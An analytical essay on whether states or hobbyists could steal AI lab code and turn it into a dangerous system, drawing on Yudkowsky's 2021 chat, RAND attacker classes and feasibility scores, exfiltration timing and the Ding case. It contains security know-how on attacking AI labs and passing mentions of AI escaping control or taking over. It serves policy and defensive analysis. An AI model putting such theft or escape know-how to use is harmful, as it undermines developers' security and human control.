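# Stolen AI code: whether cost and the choice of target would stop a state or a hobbyist from building a dangerous system

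## The disagreement over stolen AI code

The theft of AI code is the unauthorised copying of the programs that a company or government uses to build an AI system. Programs are text files, so copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. People who study the dangers of advanced AI care about such theft because a careful developer cannot control what someone else does with a copy. They disagree about how much a thief would gain. Some think intelligence services can take a leading project's code more or less at will, and that copies will then spread until even amateurs have them. Others think taking the code is the easy part, because the thief must first know whose code is worth taking and then find the money to turn it into a working system.

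### The 2021 transcript

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a stark version of the first view in early September 2021, in an online chat with invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published the edited log as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Yudkowsky believed that nobody knew how to align such a system (make it reliably pursue what its builders intend), and that an unaligned one would kill everyone once it became powerful enough.

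He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build AGI first. Somebody might immediately steal the code, which would then be "rerun with higher bounds on the for loops, by China or France or whoever". If nobody did, another group would build AGI about a year later. If that group was the AI company Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back. Two years after that, AGI would start to reach Facebook's research laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from one another, and he did not see how the world could survive beyond that point. He did not specify here how the hobbyists would get AGI. They might receive stolen code or build on methods that researchers had published by then.

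Later in the chat he gave a second case, in which the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each steal a copy. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French corporations, and the outcome is the same.

A for loop makes a computer repeat an operation a set number of times. Raising its bound makes the program do more of what it already does, and the scenario depends on a thief being able to do this without understanding the program. Yudkowsky made the same point when he described an AGI with "the ability to be cranked up by adding more computing resources", and an extended period in which its builders cannot safely turn it up. He had in mind AlphaZero and MuZero, two DeepMind programs that learned to play board games at a superhuman level and that get better with more computing power. He thought that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released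 in 2020, did not scale in that way, so he expected AGI to look more like MuZero.

MuZero can use extra computing power while it is learning or while it is playing, and the difference matters a great deal to a thief. Extra computation during learning produces a better player but requires a longer or larger learning run. Extra computation during a game lets the player search further ahead and costs far less, but it requires a player that has already been trained. The phrase "higher bounds on the for loops" could describe either, and Yudkowsky did not say what either would cost.

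The scenario also assumes that a group either has AGI or lacks it, so that a stolen copy brings all of the danger at once. One reader of the MIRI discussions questioned this, suggesting that moderately capable, partly aligned systems might arrive first and make later unaligned ones a little less likely. A thief would then be acting in a world that already had some defenses.

Theft is only one of the routes to disaster Yudkowsky described, though. He also expected other projects to reach AGI independently, helped by the field's published research, perhaps within three months if the leaders stopped sharing their work only at the last moment. Proof that thieves would fail would therefore leave much of the basis for his pessimism intact, but it would rule out the fastest route and the one most open to groups that could not have built such a system themselves.

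### The opposing argument

A reply dated 15 November 2021, within weeks of the chat's publication, clearly stated the opposing view. It is linked from the copy of the transcript on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. Its author agreed that a major intelligence agency could trivially take code from any target it liked, but suggested that scaling the code up would mean gambling a lot of capital. On this view, thieves are held back by the difficulty of being confident about whose code to take, which is as hard as it is for an investor to be confident when choosing among startups. The author offered this tentatively, in a few sentences, with no figures.

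The disagreement involves two claims that need separate testing. The cost claim is that turning stolen code into a powerful system takes more money than most thieves have. The target claim is that a thief cannot tell in advance which project holds the valuable code.

Cost and uncertainty about the target each make the other a bigger obstacle. If scaling were cheap, a thief could steal from every project and try each program in turn, so not knowing the right target would hardly matter. A rich state that knew the right target would still face a large bill, but it would not be gambling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten projects look equally promising, only one has code that works, and the thief can test each project's code only by paying for a full run. A thief who picks at random has a one in ten chance of getting a working system for the price of one run, and working through the list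 would take five or six runs on average. A state might accept that, but a hobbyist who cannot afford the first run would be stopped whatever the odds.

Much of the apparent conflict over targets comes from a difference in timing. The comparison with investing in a startup fits a thief who steals early, since an investor buys in before anyone knows whether the startup will succeed. Yudkowsky was mostly thinking of a later moment, when people of doubtful loyalty would copy the code "once all hell started to visibly break loose" and the project's success was plain to everyone, including its own staff. By then, choosing a target would be much easier. It would be harder if the successful project kept its results secret, as Yudkowsky wanted projects to do, because secrecy would hide the value of the code as well as the code itself. A related objection to closure, made in the reply, is that without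 visible results, both outsiders and managers struggle to tell which researchers are making progress.

The cost claim does not depend on timing in this way. A thief who knows exactly what to steal still needs the chips.

### What a thief can take

Developers make a modern AI model in two stages. In training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model does well on a set of examples, the training data. In inference, another program uses the finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and call the total for a run its training compute. Developers must pay the large cost of training before they have a model to use. Inference costs money each time, so its total cost depends on how much the owner uses the model.

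"Code" means the programs for both stages and excludes the weights. Someone who steals it has the instructions for making a model but not the trained model itself.

| What the thief takes | What it is | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The programs that train and run the model | The weights, the training data, the chips for a training run, and often the practical skill to make the programs work elsewhere |
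| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | A program that can run them, and chips for inference; no training run |
| Algorithmic insight | A technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI better or cheaper, in code or in someone's head | Working programs that use it, and everything the thief of code lacks |
| Training data | The text, images or other examples the model learns from | Programs, chips, and the methods that made the data useful |

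Yudkowsky described a similar scale when he complained about how researchers publish their work. It runs from keeping a result private to announcing it, publishing a paper that explains the method, releasing the code, and finally releasing the model itself. He argued that each further step uses up more of the time left before somebody builds AGI. The scale applies equally to theft, because a thief who takes something further along it has less work left to do.

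Elsewhere in the chat he was less precise. He said the agencies steal "a copy of the code", but when he worried about insiders he described system administrators as having access to both the code and the models. If "code" includes the models, the thief also gets the weights and avoids the largest expense in the cost claim. The opposing argument properly applies to theft of the code alone, which leaves the thief with more to do.

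Insight fits awkwardly in the table because it can leak without anyone stealing files. Yudkowsky imagined a company where 150 people all know the important ideas and some of them chat about them with outsiders over a beer. Someone who learns an idea this way has no program to run, but a competent laboratory may need little more than the idea.

### Two meanings of "dangerous system"

A stolen system may be dangerous because of what its holder wants. For instance, a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon is dangerous in this way if it does exactly what its user asks. A system may also be dangerous because nobody controls it, whatever its holder wants. Yudkowsky feared this second kind of danger. In his example, France's three corporations mean no harm.

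The November reply, by contrast, argued that some designs would fail to do anything interesting unless their builders aligned them, so it treated a person deliberately telling an AI to seize power as a greater worry than an accident. The two sides were therefore partly discussing different dangers. A well-meaning thief is as bad as a malicious one if the danger is loss of control, but if the danger is misuse, the thief's intentions and ability to make the model obey both matter.

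How much computing power a thief needs to run a stolen model also depends on what "dangerous" means. In a later exchange on LessWrong about stolen models, one participant argued that a small group with a copy would pose little danger, since dangerous use would take an investment in chips that is hard to hide, though he admitted to being confused about what dangerous inference would cost. Another replied that producing a weapon recipe takes very little inference, and that a group which has the recipe no longer needs the model. They can both be right, because a capable model needs little computing power to write a few pages of expert instructions, while a system that outwits governments presumably has to run at scale for some time. Another reader of the 2021 chat doubted that even a superhuman system in French or Chinese hands could take over the world, given that Russia, with thousands of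 geniuses and a large army, could not.

### From theft to a working system

A thief who starts with nothing and wants a dangerous system of either kind has five things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Pick the target, which means finding out which project has code worth stealing.
2. Steal the code, and get out with a complete copy.
3. Make it work on different machines, without the people who wrote it.
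4. Pay for training, in chips, data centres and power, bought or rented.
5. Run the result for long enough, and on enough chips, to do harm.

A failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of overall success is the product of five chances, each of them conditional on success at the steps before:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The condition affects each figure. The third, for example, is the chance that a thief who already has the right code can make it work, which is higher than the chance that a thief picked at random could do so. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. They cover a state with a capable intelligence service and a hobbyist, meaning a person or small group with at most hundreds of thousands of dollars and no state backing.

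| Step | State (invented) | Hobbyist (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steal the code | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Make it work | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Pay for training | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| Run the result | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All five | about 0.15 | 0.0000005 |

The state has about a 15% chance of success, although none of its steps looks very difficult. The hobbyist's chance is one in two million. If somebody posted the code on the internet and everyone knew what it was, the hobbyist's first two probabilities would rise to 1, and the overall chance would improve a hundredfold, to one in 20,000. It would stay that low only because of the cost of training. If the hobbyist could also train the model for the price of a laptop, the chance would be one in 20.

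None of the state's figures is close to zero, so a defender has to lower one. Cutting the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.1 brings the total to about 2 per cent. Hiding the target from the state, so that its first figure falls from 0.5 to 0.05, lowers the total slightly more. Making theft certain to succeed, however, raises the total only to 19 per cent. The view that theft is not the main barrier rests on this arithmetic, since the result depends on the other steps when a thief already steals well.

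Whether a thief can afford to train the model depends partly on how long the thief can wait, because fewer chips can do the same run more slowly. If the original project trained its model in four months, a state with a fifth of the chips would need twenty months, and a hobbyist with a hundred-thousandth of them would need more than 33,000 years. Yudkowsky estimated that independent projects would catch up in a year or two, so even the state might finish after others had built the same thing without stealing.

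Multiplying the figures for each step can also understate a thief's chances. The formula describes one attempt by one route, but a state can try again after a failed burglary or steal from three projects at once. The same resources can also help at several steps. A government that already owns large data centres probably employs engineers who can make foreign code work, so its figures for the third and fourth steps rise together. A near-zero figure for one step offers no protection if the thief can bypass that step, as a hobbyist who has the finished weights avoids the cost of training.

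## How a thief decides whose code to steal

Before stealing any code, a thief must work out which project leads and which of its many methods account for the lead. If the project has not yet released the system its code is meant to produce, the thief must also guess whether the code will work on far more chips than anyone has tried it on. The November 2021 reply to Yudkowsky treated these judgments as a single difficulty, like choosing among startups. Finding the leader has become much easier since then, but the other two judgments are about as hard as they were.

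### Finding the leader

In 2021 an outsider who wanted to rank AI projects had to rely mostly on research papers, demonstrations and reputation. Companies now sell access to their best released models, so anyone with a credit card can give each model the same hard problems and compare the answers. Independent groups also run standard tests on new models and publish the scores. A company's revenue is a rough guide to how useful customers find its models. Data centres are too big to hide from satellites, and their size suggests how much training their owners expect to do. Job advertisements and well-known researchers' job changes provide a little more information. A hobbyist can follow nearly all of this for the price of a few subscriptions, so a state has no great advantage here.

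These signals can mislead, because developers can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, revenue depends on salesmanship as well as quality, and a company may keep a better model to itself for months. They also rank models, which can be a poor guide to the quality of the code. A model may be the best available because its developer spent ten times as much on training as its rivals. Its code may be ordinary, and a thief without the same money would get only an ordinary model from it. The code most worth stealing belongs to a project that gets good results from little computing power. If two companies' models score the same but one company used a tenth of the computation, the models rank equally in public, although the more efficient company's code is worth far more to a thief, especially a poor one. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, so outsiders have to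 estimate it.

### Finding the methods that matter

A complete copy of a company's code contains its best techniques along with failed experiments, abandoned versions and routine housekeeping, and often nothing marks which is which. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that the valuable techniques are often ideas small enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They also exist partly in documents, messages and people's heads, so the explanation of why a piece of code matters may not be in the code. A thief can easily copy everything and sort it later, but sorting requires skilled people and chips to run tests on.

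Even the researchers who produce a result may not see its importance, so a thief who relies on their judgment might steal the wrong work. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), gives two examples from the early months of research on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, wrote a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. He did not realise that he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. The following month two physicists at Berkeley published their observation of the first step in that process, because they had not connected their work with fission.

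In the same period, several groups knew the goal but chose the wrong method. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, found that carbon absorbs very few. Their colleague Leo Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret. Fermi thought this absurd but agreed when a senior colleague asked him to. German physicists made their own measurement later that year, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. French and British scientists also preferred deuterium, and Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. Weart cautiously suggests that publishing the figure might have changed the course of the war.

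None of these groups had stolen anything, so the case also indicates how useful a successful theft could have been. A spy with Columbia's notebooks would have had the figure, but he would still have needed to recognize it as the measurement to send home.

### Judging code that nobody has run at full size

AI researchers test new methods on small models first because small training runs are cheap. Some methods that help a small model do little for a large one, and the developer finds this out by paying for the large run. Someone who steals the code before that run knows even less than the developer. The thief can repeat the small tests and throw out code that fails them, but is then still as unsure about the large run as the developer was. Waiting until the developer has released the finished system removes most of this doubt, but it means starting later.

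### What the uncertainty costs

A simple model shows who loses most from not knowing the target. Take again ten projects that look alike from outside, only one of which has the valuable code, and suppose that an attempted theft succeeds half the time. A thief who tries *k* of *N* projects, each once, gets the code with probability

P = ½ × k/N

An intelligence service that tries all ten projects therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a thief with a single attempt has a 5% chance. If that thief can first narrow the field to two projects, the chance rises to 25%.

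The service and the uninformed single thief get the same return per attempt, five percentage points, so if an attempt is worth its cost to one, it is worth its cost to the other. But the service can afford to keep trying until its overall chance of success is respectable, while the thief makes only one attempt, which usually fails. Uncertainty about the target therefore shuts out people who cannot pay for many attempts, but is only an inconvenience to a rich service. This fits the comparison with startups, whose investors are rarely confident about any one company and so buy shares in many.

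Spreading the risk works less well once the thief has to train models. Suppose, as before, that the thief can tell good code from bad only by doing a full training run, and stops after finding good code. The last column of the table gives the average number of runs the thief pays for to get one working system.

| Thief | Thefts attempted | Chance of getting the code | Training runs per success |
|---|---|---|---|
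| Tries every project | 10 | 50% | about 8 |
| Picks one at random | 1 | 5% | 10 |
| Narrows the field to two, then picks one | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| Knows the right project | 1 | 50% | 1 |

An intelligence service that steals from every target gets five programs on average, most of them useless, and has to find out which ones are useful. Not knowing this in advance adds few burglaries, but the service needs many more chips to test what it stole. The claim that the difficulty of choosing a target would stop a thief is most persuasive here, because that difficulty adds to the cost of building the system. Small-scale tests that need few chips weaken the claim, to the extent that their results can be trusted.

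Knowing which target to choose also helps a thief with one attempt more than skill at burglary does. Perfect technique would raise the chance of success from 5% to 10%, while narrowing the possible targets to two would raise it to 25%.

The model overstates the service's chances by assuming that attempts do not affect one another. If each theft had a 10% chance of exposing the whole campaign and ending it, the service's chance of getting the code would fall from 50% to about 33%. The model also assumes that only one project has code worth stealing, which understates both thieves' chances. If three of the ten projects had it, the single random attempt would succeed 15% of the time, and the service that tried all ten would get at least one good copy 87.5% of the time.

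### A lead that lasts seven weeks

The leading projects are close together, at least in public rankings. A table published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the lead changing hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. If a theft took six months from planning to a usable copy, the lead would typically change hands three or four times in that time.

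That pace is a problem for a thief who wants to overtake the leader. A state that hopes for a commercial or military advantage over its rivals gains little from code that they have already improved on. But old code can still be dangerous. If a model trained with January's code could help someone make a biological weapon, or could escape its owner's control, then so could a model trained with the same code in July. Yudkowsky's scenario concerns this kind of danger, which does not depend on who is ahead. A group that builds AGI a year late still builds it, though newer defences might have reduced the danger by then.

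Staleness also matters less to a thief who can steal repeatedly than to one who gets in once and has only that day's code. An intelligence service with an agent on a company's staff, or with lasting access to its computers, can collect each new version as the company writes it, and each theft after the first may add little cost.

Rapid turnover also weakens the target claim because projects that take turns leading probably have code of nearly equal quality. A company that slips to second place in March still has the code it led with in February. This makes the case with three good targets in ten more realistic than the case with one. However, the ranking covers only released models, and some changes of leader may reflect who finished an expensive training run that month. The table also cannot rule out the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, in which one project makes a private breakthrough and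 moves far ahead of the rest.

### What Flyorov read in the journals

A project may reveal itself by hiding its results. Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, joined the army after the German invasion and became a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he kept following uranium research in his spare time and noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly published articles on it before the war, no longer did. He concluded that the work had become secret and that somebody abroad was building an atomic bomb. He wrote about this to leading scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin. A 1995 New York Review of Books review of historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* gives the same account and adds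 that Flyorov was right about the American project.

American physicists had created this silence themselves. In June 1940 Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. According to Weart, Breit's committee had complete control of American publication on fission within a few weeks, with no government involvement. The physicists mainly wanted to keep information from Germany. TIME told its readers about the voluntary censorship, so they could learn of it without noticing the missing papers themselves. It reported that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had so little non-secret work left to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

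Flyorov learned that a project probably existed, and roughly where. He could not learn from the journals which laboratory had the best ideas, which route to a bomb it was taking, or whether the bomb would work. He was also unusually well placed to notice the gap in publication, because he knew the field and a steady flow of papers had stopped within a short time.

Silence in the journals is weaker evidence of a secret project when other causes are likely to produce it. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were doing other war work. A German reading Soviet journals might have noticed a similar gap and wrongly inferred a Soviet bomb. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret project would silence the journals nine times in ten and ordinary war work three times in ten. Silence would then triple the odds that a project exists, raising a reader's estimate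 from one in four to one in two. That may justify sending a spy to look, but it would hardly justify the cost of a bomb programme.

Szilard had made a similar guess in January 1939 on much thinner evidence. A secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris to another physicist, which mentioned that Frédéric Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard decided that Joliot's group must be studying fission. He was right, but Weart found that Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when the telegram's recipient left Paris, and it is unclear what the telegram was about.

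The effect of Flyorov's letters is uncertain. Sergei Kaftanov, who was in charge of science on the Soviet defence committee, later recalled them as one of the essential reasons for starting a bomb programme. The New York Review of Books is more doubtful, because Soviet spies had already sent Moscow better information. Quotations from the letters may also be unreliable, since a Russian paper from 2000 discusses distorted versions that other people had published.

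The episode still shows the risk of going quiet only when a project has something to hide, as Yudkowsky feared the leaders would do. A laboratory that has published regularly on one subject and then abruptly stops gives outsiders the kind of clue Flyorov had. If every leading company publishes little about its methods, as is now common, another company's silence does not make it stand out. A project therefore reveals less if it adopts secrecy early and keeps to it whether its results are good or bad.

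### Spies, decoys and public leaks

The better information came from a Soviet agent in Britain, almost certainly the civil servant John Cairncross. He passed on the report of a British scientific committee, code-named MAUD, which had concluded in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and that nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the material from Cairncross's spy ring suspiciously good. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* adds that he considered reports of British and American atomic research a likely ploy to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Stalin ordered a project only on 28 September 1942, after news of German work had arrived by another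 route.

These accounts describe no British decoy. The fear of one may have been enough to slow the Soviets down, but because the Germans were outside Moscow, nobody can say how much of the delay it explains. Soviet agents went on to supply important information in 1942 and 1943 about the start of the American project, according to *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944).

Even then the Soviet leadership committed little money until it had seen a bomb work. In May 1945 the project's leaders asked for about 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin turned the work into a crash programme after the bombing of Hiroshima that August, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. The timing has more than one cause, since the end of the war freed some of those resources. But it fits the view that a thief hesitates to spend heavily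 on an unproven secret. The public release of a powerful AI model would give a government similar proof.

A company could plant decoys, such as training programs that look plausible but produce poor models. Adding ten convincing decoys to the ten projects in the model would cut the chance of success for a single random attempt from 5% to 2.5%. A service that tried all twenty would keep its 50% chance, but it would have to attempt twice as many thefts and pay for many more training runs. Dividing a project into compartments, so that each employee knows only part of it, would also make the good code harder to identify, because an informant could vouch for only one part. Both measures also hinder the company's own staff, who need to find the good code too.

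Insiders can undo much of this protection. One well-placed employee can tell a thief which methods matter and what happened when the company tried them on a larger model, information that no benchmark could provide. The security specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated the use of human sources as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states, though this rating is expert judgment and not a count of real cases. Employees may also reveal the same things without meaning to, in a casual conversation or a conference talk, where a hobbyist with the right friends could hear them as easily as a spy.

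After a public leak, nobody has to search for the right code to steal. In August 1945 the United States government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists used it, along with stolen material, to choose among the possible routes to a bomb. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, quotes the people who wrote a physics book soon afterwards. They maintained that any physicist, whether American, Russian, Indian or Chinese, could work out the book's contents from the Smyth Report and recent literature.

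Leaked AI code would spread in a similar way if people knew what it was, and hobbyists could read other people's test results for free. Code that leaked before anyone had used it to train a large model would be much less useful to them, because somebody would still have to pay for a large training run to find out whether it worked.

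## Whether an intelligence service can steal it

Yudkowsky and the November 2021 reply both assumed, without giving evidence, that a major intelligence agency could steal the code of a project it had chosen. Evidence now comes from security specialists' estimates of what different attackers could do, and from a few thefts from AI companies that have become public. The specialists think the most capable states have a good chance of succeeding. In the best-known public cases, however, the known or suspected thief is one person, and nobody has proved that a state was behind any of them.

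### Five classes of attacker

The American research institute RAND (2024) studied how AI companies could protect the weights of their best models from theft. It listed 38 methods of attack, or attack vectors, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a known flaw in outdated software. Others involve spies, break-ins, or tampering with equipment before the company receives it. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then described five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the class with the same number.

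| Attackers | One operation, roughly | Examples from the matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1: standard commercial security products and good login practices |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | SL3: narrow, monitored ways of using the weights; a programme against insider theft |
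| OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: safeguards built into hardware; four independent layers of security |
| OC5: the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5: a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, so the threat a company faces from a state depends on how badly that state wants its secrets. A hobbyist normally belongs in OC1 or OC2, but one who works for the company belongs in OC3, because RAND puts insiders there whatever their budget.

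In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights. They kept 38 methods of attack and added six, including former employees, conversations that draw information out of employees, and strangers who can see a screen. Neither framework treats code separately, but the later one comes closer because code is one of the places where insights are found.

### What the experts judged feasible

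For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such companies. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and two studied insider threats. They estimated how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each method. The scale rises in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of up to 20% to 5 for more than 80%. RAND's scores below show how quickly some methods become too difficult for an amateur.

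| Kind of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees into helping | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with outside code the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

OC5 attackers have a better than 80% chance of succeeding with 20 of the 38 methods. Amateurs have at most a 20% chance with 28 of them, and at most 60% with the other 10.

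These are the odds that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights, not that the whole theft succeeds, and they assume the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A real theft usually takes several steps. If it takes three and each has an 85% chance of working, the thief succeeds about 61% of the time, but at 50% per step that falls to 12.5%. Having several independent routes improves the thief's chances. If there are five and each has a 20% chance, there is a 67% chance that at least one works. This is why RAND warns companies that extra protection against hackers does not make up for weak protection against spies.

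The scores are also less precise than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND combined their answers into what it calls a "center of mass" instead of calculating an average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, physical access and what states can do, where fewer of them would have had direct experience.

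The 2026 study drew on 20 specialists, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who took part remotely. They rated human sources highly for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In 2024, by contrast, bribery, extortion and the other human methods all received the lowest score for OC1 and OC2.

Part of the difference comes from what the thief wants. An amateur with $1,000 is unlikely to bribe a well-paid engineer to smuggle out an enormous file, but can buy a researcher a drink at a conference and ask about work. The scoring may also explain part of the difference. The 2026 participants answered yes or no to whether a method was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most participants thought the method was possible, rather than that it had an 80% chance of success.

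### Moving a terabyte, a program or an idea

The weights of a leading model take up a great deal of storage, and RAND put the figure in the terabytes. One terabyte is eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

That gives a company most of a day to notice. The company can also slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, the same theft would take about three months.

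Code is far smaller than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. A system with 50,000 lines of 40 characters each would take up two megabytes. The table compares that with a terabyte of weights and with a company's entire codebase, whose size of ten gigabytes is only a guess.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
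|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| All the company's code | 10 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| One training system | 2 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| An idea | A few sentences | No network needed | No network needed |

A data-transfer limit that would delay theft of the weights by three months would delay theft of the training system by only sixteen seconds. RAND's experts disagreed on whether such limits work even for weights. Some thought them extremely useful and not disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance to legitimate users.

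A company can also protect the weights more easily than the code. It can keep them on a few guarded servers and let staff use the model through a program that doesn't give them the file. Some of RAND's experts said that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. But programmers have to read and change code to do their jobs, so copies end up on many machines.

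Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing the work into compartments as the main remedy. At the highest levels, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site. Most participants with a background in intelligence thought advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, was essential against states. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money.

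Size protects code a little. An employee can remember an idea but not 50,000 lines of code, so a thief who wants working programs has to copy files, which can leave traces.

### The claim that states can take what they want

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a version of this claim in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays he published in June 2024. He argued that security at the leading AI companies was far too weak to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and that China could steal the methods their lead depended on.

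RAND's findings support much of this. In 2024 it did not believe anyone could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It also said no company could yet reach SL5. However, some of its experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

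States also spend less on each theft than the cost of developing their tools suggests, because an agency that has found a flaw in widely used software can use it against many targets at little extra cost. But an agency can carry out only a limited number of operations. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Even if the number has since multiplied, agencies also have foreign armies, ministries and weapons programmes to target. A state that considers AI code one of hundreds of useful targets will make an OC4 attempt, which a well-defended company might survive.

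Companies with large security budgets have already had source code stolen or exposed to tampering. RAND cites a break-in at Google that became public in 2010, in which the intruders could have altered the company's source code. Google traced the attack to China. RAND also cites the 2022 theft of Microsoft source code by Lapsus$, a criminal group whose known members included teenagers. The Google break-in fits the claim about states, but the Microsoft theft suggests that criminal groups can also steal from companies of that size.

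### Known thefts from AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company required little hacking. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This technology is used to train large models, but the charges did not concern a trained model. The total was more than 1,000 files, according to a 2025 indictment. Ding downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

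He was already involved with two Chinese companies. One had offered to make him chief technology officer, and he founded the other, Zhisuan, in 2023. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof but let the other seven stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction,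 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the ruling on the espionage counts.

Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai to show a link to the Chinese state. He wrote in it that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). But he applied in late 2023, and the judge's ruling concerned what he knew or intended while he was taking the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

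On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies tied to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had given Zhisuan seed money, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department accused Zhisuan of taking part in the theft or knowingly benefiting from it, but this accusation against a private company does not show that the Chinese government directed Ding. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

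Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that, according to its sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. No other attribution has been made public. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries.

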